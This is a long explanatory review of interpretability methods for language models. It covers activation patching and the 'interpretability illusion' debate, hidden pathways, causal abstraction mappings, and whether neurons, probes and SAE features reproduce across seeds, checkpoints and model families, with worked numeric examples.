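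Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from changes to their input. They suggest that the models detect that something is unusual, not that somebody has altered their internal state. Shiller (2026) repeated earlier experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection*. He calls the evidence "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of it. He adds that the most promising models are ones that only their developers can test this way.

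Nobody has yet determined whether the contrast set used to build a steering vector explains a model's reports about the injected concept. *Who else is steering* raised this question but could not reproduce the introspection effect in a small Qwen model. With a model that does show the effect, a researcher could build three vectors for each word, two using separate sets of ordinary nouns as the contrast and one using closely related words. The similarity between the first two would show how much variation to expect from sampling alone. If all three led the model to name the same concept, the contrast set would be an unlikely explanation for its reports.

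## Swapping activations between inputs

To patch along a direction, the researcher runs the model on a base input and replaces the activation's component along that direction with its value from a source input, rather than choosing how far to push the activation, as in steering. If the direction encodes the concept that distinguishes the two inputs, the output should change to fit the source input.

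For a base activation **a**, a source activation **b** and a direction **v** of length 1, the patched activation is **a** + (**b**·**v** − **a**·**v**)**v**. In the film example, the "delight" and "bore" sentences score 2.0 and 0.6 on the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Patching the "bore" score into the "delight" activation, (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), adds −1.4 times the direction and gives (1.16, 0.5, −0.12). Steering adds an arbitrary amount of the direction, but patching uses a score that the network produces for the "bore" sentence. However, the network may never produce the three new numbers together, so a patch can succeed for the wrong reason.

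### A patch that works through an unused number

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every real review, though raising it would push the network's verdict towards "favourable". This layer therefore contributes nothing to the verdict, and the network must be judging reviews by some other route.

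Suppose the base is an unfavourable review with activation (−1, 0), and the source is a favourable one with activation (1, 0). Their scores on the direction (1, 1)/√2 are −1/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2. The patch therefore adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the base activation.

| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Moves towards "favourable" |
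| The first number alone | (1, 0) | None |
| The second number alone | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |

The patch works only by giving the second number a value that it never has in real data, although its success makes the direction seem to encode sentiment. Testing on new reviews would not reveal this problem, because the arithmetic is the same for every pair. A probe along this direction would not reveal it either, because it would classify every review correctly.

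Makelov and colleagues propose splitting the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then patching along each part separately. If the effect depends on combining the two parts, the direction is suspect. Patching the whole layer is another useful check, because it copies a complete activation that the network produced.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in GPT-2 small, using a task where the model completes sentences about Mary and John. The model has to work out which name appears twice and predict the other one. Earlier research had found that it does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes this order. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as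 intended.

They searched the neurons in the eighth layer's MLP and the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP is a block that processes each token separately, and it seemed to matter little for this task. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on later layers.

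The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's log-odds for the correct name over the wrong one. At 0% the log-odds are unchanged, and above 100% they favor the wrong name on average. The figures in brackets are the shares of predictions that switched to the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
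| Only the part that later layers read | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Only the part that later layers ignore | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the whole MLP slightly *strengthens* the preference for the correct name. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. (No part of the residual stream is ignored by everything that follows, so Makelov and colleagues split that direction according to what three important attention heads read. This may be why its "ignored" part still had some effect.)

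Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. An effective direction in this MLP is therefore poor evidence that the MLP learned anything about name order. They expect similar directions in many MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

They also found such directions in the larger GPT-2 XL, where a patch could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". These patches closely resemble ROME, a method that edits a model's weights to change a fact. This would explain an earlier finding that ROME can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

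### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the evidence and the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard a direction that flips only 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, especially since their search in the residual stream found one that flipped about 70%.

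Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so one of them can matter without changing it alone. On average, the unpatched model favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference in log-odds leaves roughly 6 to 1. This is a large effect for one direction in one layer, but the direction is far from controlling the answer.

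The reply's criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may just force one particular answer. The criticism doesn't apply to the name-order result, which they tested on new sentences.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the split can reject a correct direction. Their example is a toy network from the original paper that turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Both sides accept that the third number carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third number changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along that part raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change.

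That figure holds only if the read part keeps its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, gives 5, the full effect. Under the patching formula, rescaling therefore lessens the problem, whereas Wu and colleagues say it would make it worse. Their broader criticism still holds for this network. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so the suspect direction through the first two numbers has the same rescaled read part and also passes.

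The main disagreement is about what counts as a real part of the model. Wu and colleagues point out that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well include an ignored part. They call the effect a fact about the geometry of representations. In the two-number example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1), which has the opposite effect to patching along (1, 1)/√2. One could therefore say the layer contains two sentiment directions whose effects always cancel.

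Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no general definition of the true explanation, but they think near-perfect cancellation is unlikely to be common. They also treat MLPs and attention heads as meaningful units because these do different jobs in the model. If researchers may freely mix activations from different components, it is much harder to justify calling the MLP direction illusory.

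Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, offer a way to settle much of this by asking what the patch is supposed to show. The MLP result supports the claim that changing activations along this direction *can* change the answer, but not the claim that the model uses the direction when it processes ordinary sentences, which is what "encodes" usually implies. The two camps also share authors. Christopher Potts co-wrote both the reply and the paper by Grant and colleagues, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

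### How often do patches use a hidden route?

Patching easily produces unnatural activations. Suppose all the activations for one concept lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations with three common methods, including DAS. Many are harmless because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. Others activate parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs, which the researchers call hidden pathways.

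Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell when a patch succeeds only by activating an otherwise dormant pathway. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts but could activate when a patch pushed later layers outside their usual range. Switching the pathways off showed which successful patches depended on them.

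Liu and Chen trained DAS directions with the more detectable kinds of pathway present. When the task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that", the pathways supplied most of the push towards the new answer in 81–100% of successful swaps. On subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%. Training rewards any direction that changes the output, so it can favour one that uses a hidden pathway over one that uses the model's own mechanism.

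On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far the patched activation lay from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway. Liu and Chen had more success by limiting each neuron in the later layers to its range on natural inputs with the same output, then measuring how much of the patch's effect disappeared.

They then applied this check to the unmodified models. With standard patches, at most 0.8% of successes in any group relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The possible exception was Qwen 2.5 7B on subject-verb agreement, where 49 of 154 successes showed signs of a hidden route when they barred DAS from using the most obvious directions.

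This offers some reassurance about ordinary patches, but less than it seems to. The check caught 80–94% of the successes through planted pathways when individual neurons were outside their usual range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, rather than the neurons inside an MLP, where the original illusion appeared.

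### Can the content move to another prompt?

A component may pass several tests without carrying the specific content that researchers attribute to it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. He asked four questions about each head or group of heads:

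- **Necessity:** does ablation damage the behaviour?
- **Decodability:** can a probe read task information from the activation?
- **Reversal:** does restoring the original activation in the same prompt repair the damage?
- **Transfer:** does moving the activation to another prompt make the model do the source prompt's computation?

In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 on prompts about times, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Probes could decode task information from these heads. Restoring the leading head's activation while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the effect. A researcher might reasonably have concluded that this head signals whether to add or subtract.

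Quirke then patched the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. In a control where both prompts asked for the same computation, the patch raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.338. This means the patch was moving something general about the source prompt. Without the control, the first result would have looked like evidence for an "addition" signal.

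Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests, and all of them failed the fourth. Some patches had almost no effect, some moved the answer the wrong way, and others did no better than their controls. He ran the full set of transfer controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type.

The failures also don't prove that the heads lack the content. To check that his method could detect a transfer, Quirke added a known task vector to Qwen's activations. This raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The head experiments also used explicit instructions, so a signal might have been present but too weak to override them. In a small model trained for the purpose, a transfer did override the instruction, but only one of three training runs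 produced a state suitable for this test.

### Mappings that fit any network

Researchers also use patching to support larger claims, such as that a network implements a particular algorithm. In causal abstraction, they look for a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If changing a variable in the algorithm and patching the corresponding activations lead to the same answers, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a linear mapping, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions.

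The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without linearity or a similar limit, a perfect mapping exists between almost any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has activations leading to each possible answer. A sufficiently complex mapping can then identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and supply an activation that makes the network output that answer.

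The theorem shows only that such mappings exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train them. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the same kind of two-name sentences. Their algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With a complex non-linear mapping, patches produced the algorithm's answer 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

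Linear mappings were more informative. In the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues take this as intuitive support for linear mappings, but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

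Testing on new data exposes some of these false matches. The non-linear mapping's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training set. But the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 still worked on new names, so this test isn't enough to validate a single direction. Repeating the search with random weights in the same component is a more direct check, and the misleading direction would have failed it.

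## Repeating the finding across seeds and checkpoints

A direction can pass every test described so far and still be peculiar to one training run. The closest replication is to train the same network again with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Researchers then have to decide what counts as the same neuron in the new run, because neurons are numbered arbitrarily.

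Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output of the network unchanged. Suppose a second run of the three-neuron network from the film example learns identical neurons but puts the old first neuron last. The "delight" sentence now produces (0.5, 1.0, 2.0) instead of (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), and the "bore" sentence produces (2.0, 0.0, 1.0). On the old direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), the two sentences score 1.9 and 2.0, so the direction seems to have stopped working. On the reordered direction, (0, 0.8, 0.6), they score 2.0 and 0.6, as before. Researchers can therefore repeat a claim about a direction only if they state it as a recipe, such as "the average for favourable reviews minus the average for unfavourable ones", and follow the recipe again in each network.

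### Five ways to be the same

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which parts of two networks can correspond. The examples in the table are invented.

| Axis | What the two networks share | Example for a sentiment unit |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The part does the same job | Ablating it makes both models worse at judging reviews |
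| Position | The part is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | It is halfway through both models |
| Development | The part appears at the same point in training | It appears after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Relations | The part interacts with other parts in the same way | It reads from heads that attend to emotive words in both |
| Configuration | The part has a similar geometry in the weights or activations | It makes the same angle with the direction for anger in both |

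Trott considers function the only thing two parts must share to count as doing the same thing. By that standard, the sentiment neurons found when two teams retrained OpenAI's model are only a partial match, because they predicted sentiment but the retests did not establish that the new models used them. Their reversed sign doesn't matter. In that kind of network, flipping the sign of a neuron and its connections has no effect on the output, and neither does renumbering the neuron.

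Trott tested position and development on a simple kind of attention head that attends mainly to the preceding token. Each head's score is the average share of its attention that it places on that token. If the shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at the second, third and fourth tokens of a sentence, the head scores 0.8. Trott computed these scores for nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and at 16 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training).

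At all four sizes, such heads emerged around training step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens, and slightly earlier in the larger models. The curves showing each run's strongest head over time had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at roughly the same time will correlate strongly.

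The heads' position varied more, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A claim that a head in layer 3 attends to the previous token would therefore have failed in some seeds, but a claim that a previous-token head appears around step 1,000 would have held. Trott points out that the study measured only where the heads attend, so it doesn't show that they serve the same function in each run.

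### How many neurons recur

The standard measurement for single neurons comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024). They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four models whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

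The best match among tens of thousands of neurons will look fairly good by chance, so they also needed a baseline. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which is roughly the random-rotation null model described earlier, and searched again. A neuron's excess correlation is

ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

Here M is the set of other models, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron *i* and neuron *j* of model *m*, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the same correlation after the rotation. Suppose a neuron's highest correlations in the four other models are 0.82, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.76, which average 0.79, and its highest correlations after the rotation average 0.25. Its excess correlation is 0.79 − 0.25 = 0.54, just above the 0.5 that Gurnee and colleagues required to call a neuron "universal".

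Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%). Neurons that passed usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, one responded to medical text, and one fired when the previous token contained a comma. Neurons with a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them, and the matches tended to be at similar depths.

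The measure tests whether a concept has its own neuron in every run. A second model may well represent the same concept along a direction that mixes many neurons, so these figures don't mean that 95% or more of what a model represents is specific to its seed. A neuron whose best matches average 0.85 but whose baseline is 0.40 fails because its excess of 0.45 is below the 0.5 threshold, although its raw match is closer than that of the neuron in the example. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.

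Given this result, someone who finds an interesting neuron in one model should expect that a retrained copy will probably have no single neuron like it, unless a test shows otherwise.

### What checkpoints add

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed these neurons through training by comparing five GPT-2 small models at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. Changing the threshold had a much larger effect than training for longer. At the last checkpoint, the share was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6.

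More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. This persistence is much weaker evidence of generality than a match between seeds, because two checkpoints of one run share their starting weights and most of their training. A neuron formed by an accident early in the run can therefore persist to the end.

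Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero. Removing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while they report that removing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, the second result would mean that GPT-2 hardly needs about 95% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. They describe no comparison with an equal number of non-universal neurons matched for layer and activity. Without one, the experiment only suggests that universal neurons matter more than the rest.

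Checkpoints are more useful for testing an explanation's timing. If a model can already judge reviews at step 5,000 but the supposed sentiment unit appears only at step 50,000, the unit can't explain the earlier ability. A mechanism can also stop working as training continues. Li and Sreedhar's small models lost their pronoun rule this way, and a study of only one early checkpoint would have missed the change.

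Directions keep changing during training too. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained probes for seven properties, including sentiment and parts of speech, throughout the training of 50 Pythia models. Most of the information became readable between steps 1,000 and 10,000. After that, the probes' scores were fairly stable in all but the smallest models, but their directions kept changing. Even near the end of training, probes from successive checkpoints were around 20 degrees apart. A researcher should therefore retest a probe when reusing it on a later checkpoint, and train a new one to check whether the concept is still there.

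### SAE features that come and go

SAEs add another source of chance because each has its own seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same texts in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

Each feature in one SAE was paired with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for larger SAEs in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each. Even across nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

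Some of these unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well (0.865 on a scale up to 1). Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short character strings inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. A good description of a feature therefore doesn't show that the feature would appear in another run.

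The shared fraction depends heavily on the set-up. It fell as SAEs grew and rose with longer training. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison of two small SAEs, with 3,072 features each, in which 94% of features had a match. That comparison used a looser pairing rule, which considered only the decoder and let several features share a partner. But Paulo and Belrose found that relaxing the pairing rule made little difference in their data, so the size and type of the SAE probably explain more of the gap.

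*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures reproducibility feature by feature. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features were "stable", recurring in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were "unstable", recurring in at most 5%.

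Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features but only 11% of those of stable features, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases and grammatical roles.

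The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens of training, so more training didn't solve the problem. An older type of SAE, which penalises the total strength of its features instead of allowing a fixed number to be active, had almost no unstable features. But at a similar number of active features, it explained only 83% of the variation in activations, compared with 89% for the main type.

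### Different features, same subspace

An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Suppose one SAE finds three features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). The directions within each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so under the 0.7 rule the two SAEs share no features.

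*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives evidence of something like this in GPT-2. The main dimensions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among those of another. A test on artificial data shows how this can arise. The researchers built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly every time, but a typical feature from the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs.

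The evidence from GPT-2 fits this explanation less well. Its unstable features effectively occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Placing a feature in so large a space does little to narrow down its direction. The researchers also don't claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

A label such as "kindness" can reasonably describe something about the layer's activations if the feature recurs in nearly every SAE, but if it appears in only one SAE out of ten, the label describes how that SAE happened to divide them up. In that case, a researcher could look for a group of features that spans the same subspace in every run, and ablate or patch the whole subspace instead of one direction. Another option is to use only features that recur. The GPT-2 researchers pooled the most reproducible features from several runs into a new SAE, which explained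 almost as much variation as an ordinary one after brief further training.

Recurrence across seeds shows that a feature isn't an accident of the SAE's starting weights, but the language model may still not use it. A recurring direction may also be active on different inputs in different runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that SAEs' directions can be fairly stable while their activations on each input are not. Since a description like "kindness" is about when a feature is active, researchers should compare both the directions and their activations on the same texts.

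### Which seed changed?

Results reported "across seeds" can be misleading because two studies may vary entirely different things between runs. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined "archetypal" SAEs, which build each direction as a weighted average of typical activations and had seemed unusually stable. In the original comparison, the runs used different data orders but started from the same set of typical activations, so their directions were identical before training began.

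When Brzozowski and Chung initialized archetypal SAEs randomly, their advantage in consistency across runs disappeared. Brzozowski and Chung measured the distance from each direction in one run to its nearest neighbour in another, where 0 means identical. After 50 million tokens, the average distance was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones. They recommend plotting this distance from the first training step, because a starting distance of zero means the runs were not independent.

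They also note that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement. If all of a layer's activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, any two of them will look similar. In Pythia-160M, typical activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with one another. Subtracting the overall mean reduced this to 0.002.

A shared start may also have affected a study of how the amount of training data affects SAEs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE, the share of features with a close match in the largest run rose from 2% to 17% and then 29% as the training data increased. Reconstruction scores were already close to those of the largest run, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that individual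 features will recur.

In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same number in both SAEs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). Feature numbers are arbitrary, so this would be very unlikely in independent runs. It suggests that the SAEs had the same starting weights. If so, fully independent runs might agree even less. The same concern applies to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for all of them, so matches between features in different layers may partly reflect the shared seed.

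| What changes | What stays the same | Explanation that a repeat success counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the probe or SAE | The language model and the texts | The tool happened to settle on this direction |
| Texts used to train the probe or SAE | The language model and the tool's starting weights | The direction reflects one sample of texts |
| Starting weights of the language model, order of its training data, or both | The model's design and the analysis | The unit is an accident of one training run |

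van der Wal and colleagues changed a model's starting weights and the order of its data together. That is fine for testing whether a finding survives retraining, but if it doesn't, the experiment can't show which of the two was responsible.

Training more SAEs on the same language model does not substitute for testing more language models. A researcher who trains ten SAEs on each of five language models has 50 results, but the sample size for a claim about what such models learn is five.

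### How much a few seeds prove

Suppose a finding fails in a fraction *f* of all the training runs that a recipe could produce. The chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when every run has succeeded:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
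| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a finding that fails in almost half of all runs. They are still much stronger evidence than one success, which rules out almost nothing. They support the claim that the finding is not a one-off, but showing that it occurs in nearly every run takes dozens of seeds. The bound also applies only to runs produced by the same recipe.

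The Pythia models show that a small sample can miss exceptions. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters went wrong during training, with sudden jumps in prediction error and drops in accuracy. A random sample of five of those runs would have a 22% chance of including neither. Researchers should decide in advance whether to exclude such runs, because a unit that is missing only from failed runs supports a different conclusion from one that is missing at random.

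An average over seeds can hide a failure. Suppose the plan requires that ablating a sentiment direction lower accuracy by at least 20 points, and the drops in five runs are 35, 33, 31, 30 and 1. The average is 26, which passes, but ablating the direction had almost no effect in one run. Reporting all five drops takes one line and lets readers see the failed run.

### Are seeds too costly?

Most researchers can't train a large language model several times, and developers rarely release more than one run. Trott considers this objection to studying multiple runs and replies that being hard to investigate doesn't make a question less important. Several groups have also published sets of repeated runs, so researchers don't have to train the models themselves.

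| Public set | Runs | Sizes | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 10 per size | Five, from 14 to 410 million parameters | 154 per run |
| Stanford's GPT-2 models | 5 per size | 124 and 355 million parameters | 600 per run |
| MultiBERTs | 25 | One size of BERT | 28 intermediate ones for 5 of the runs |

Trott analysed 36 of the Pythia runs on a 2022 Mac laptop. Testing a sentiment direction in ten models from these sets means running the same script ten times.

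Retraining the probe or SAE takes even less computing. Training a new linear probe usually takes seconds to minutes once the activations are stored. SAEs take longer, but Shi and colleagues report that training one on a small chess or Othello model takes less than a day on a single data-centre GPU. They also describe an audit of SAE benchmarks in which evaluating the SAEs took at least six times as much computing as training them. A researcher who only wants to know whether one feature's direction recurs can skip most of the evaluation, because comparing directions requires only the SAEs' weights.

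The objection is stronger for larger models. Another group trained ten versions of Llama 2 7B with different seeds but did not release them, and the largest models in the public sets have 410 million parameters. For most current models, a claim about a neuron can therefore cover only one training run. That may be all a researcher needs, for example to monitor one deployed model. But the monitor's designers should still retrain the probe or SAE with new seeds and new samples of text, since they can check whether the result depends on those choices.

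## Repeating the finding across model sizes and families

A copy of a model retrained with a new seed differs from the original only by chance. Models from another family also differ in design, training data and often size, so repeating the finding in one supports a much broader claim. A failure to repeat it is harder to interpret, because any of those differences could be the cause.

Different models tend to have layers of different widths. Gemma 2 2B's layers output 2,304 numbers and Llama 3.1 8B's output 4,096, so a direction from one can't be used directly in the other. A researcher can either use the same method to find a direction in the second model and compare the effects, or learn a map between the two activation spaces and use it to convert the original direction.

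### Rerunning the recipe

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did the largest rerun so far in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty. They then computed each pair's difference-of-averages direction in the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Researchers can't compare directions from different models number by number, but they can compare how the directions within each model relate to one another. If compassion and honesty have a cosine similarity of 0.60 in Qwen and 0.58 in Llama, that relation has recurred. Each concept has 1,035 such similarities, one with every other concept. Scherbakov and colleagues correlated these lists between the three chat models and found a median correlation of 0.987. Steering also worked in all three, with average scores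 of 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2 at each model's best setting.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it would be if the models had not all processed the same stories. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two sides of a typical pair with an AUROC of 0.986, so two concepts whose stories share vocabulary might have similar directions in any network that responds to words. To test this, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words in ten pairs with neutral nouns. In Qwen, eight of the ten directions kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the original, so the replaced words don't explain those eight. But the remaining words could differ between the two sides. Using different stories for each model, or repeating the comparison on networks with random weights, would be a stricter test.

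They suggest that for broad questions about which concepts are neighbours, one of these models can be used in place of the others. That doesn't extend to the effects of steering with the directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, repeated one procedure in three models from different families and compared the effects. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that detected the concept best was never the one that steered best. At strengths that disturbed neutral text equally, the best truthfulness probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the direction given by the difference between averages.

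### Carrying a direction across with a map

A map is usually a matrix fitted to turn model A's activation for a text into an approximation of model B's activation for the same text. Suppose A is the three-neuron network from the film example and B has two neurons. If fitting on ordinary text gives b₁ = a₁ + a₃ and b₂ = a₂, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) in A becomes (1.4, 0) in B, which a researcher can rescale for steering.

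Transferring a probe requires the opposite map, from B to A, because the probe has to score B's activations. The researcher estimates A's activation from B's and then applies the weights of A's probe. Suppose the fitted estimates are a₁ = 0.5b₁ and a₃ = 0.5b₁ − 0.25b₂. The score is then 0.6 × 0.5b₁ + 0.8 × (0.5b₁ − 0.25b₂) = 0.7b₁ − 0.2b₂, so the probe in B is (0.7, −0.2). It scores the "delight" sentence 2.0 and the "bore" sentence 0.3, compared with 2.0 and 0.6 in A.

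Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts, then measured how much performance probes and steering directions kept when transferred from model A to model B. If a transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and B's own probe has 0.97, the transferred probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85%, of the advantage over chance (0.50). Across two concepts and six ordered pairs of models, transferred probes kept 81–91% of this advantage. Transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of B's own directions, and in 11 of the 12 cases they kept a smaller share than the probes did.

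Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The maps explained only 13–47% of the variation in activations for the truthfulness and sentiment texts, compared with 48–70% for neutral text. Some of the loss in steering may therefore come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

Averages can also hide failures here. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred vectors that change the language of a response from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own vectors for some languages but barely worked for others.

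### How a map can flatter the result

A trained map between two models has its own parameters, so it can supply something that the first model lacks. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, used a linear map to connect the early layers of an image network trained only on plain colour patches to the later layers of one that recognised handwritten digits. They trained the map on colour patches to produce a particular digit for each colour. The combined network reached 100% accuracy on this task, compared with the digit network's 99.0% on real digits.

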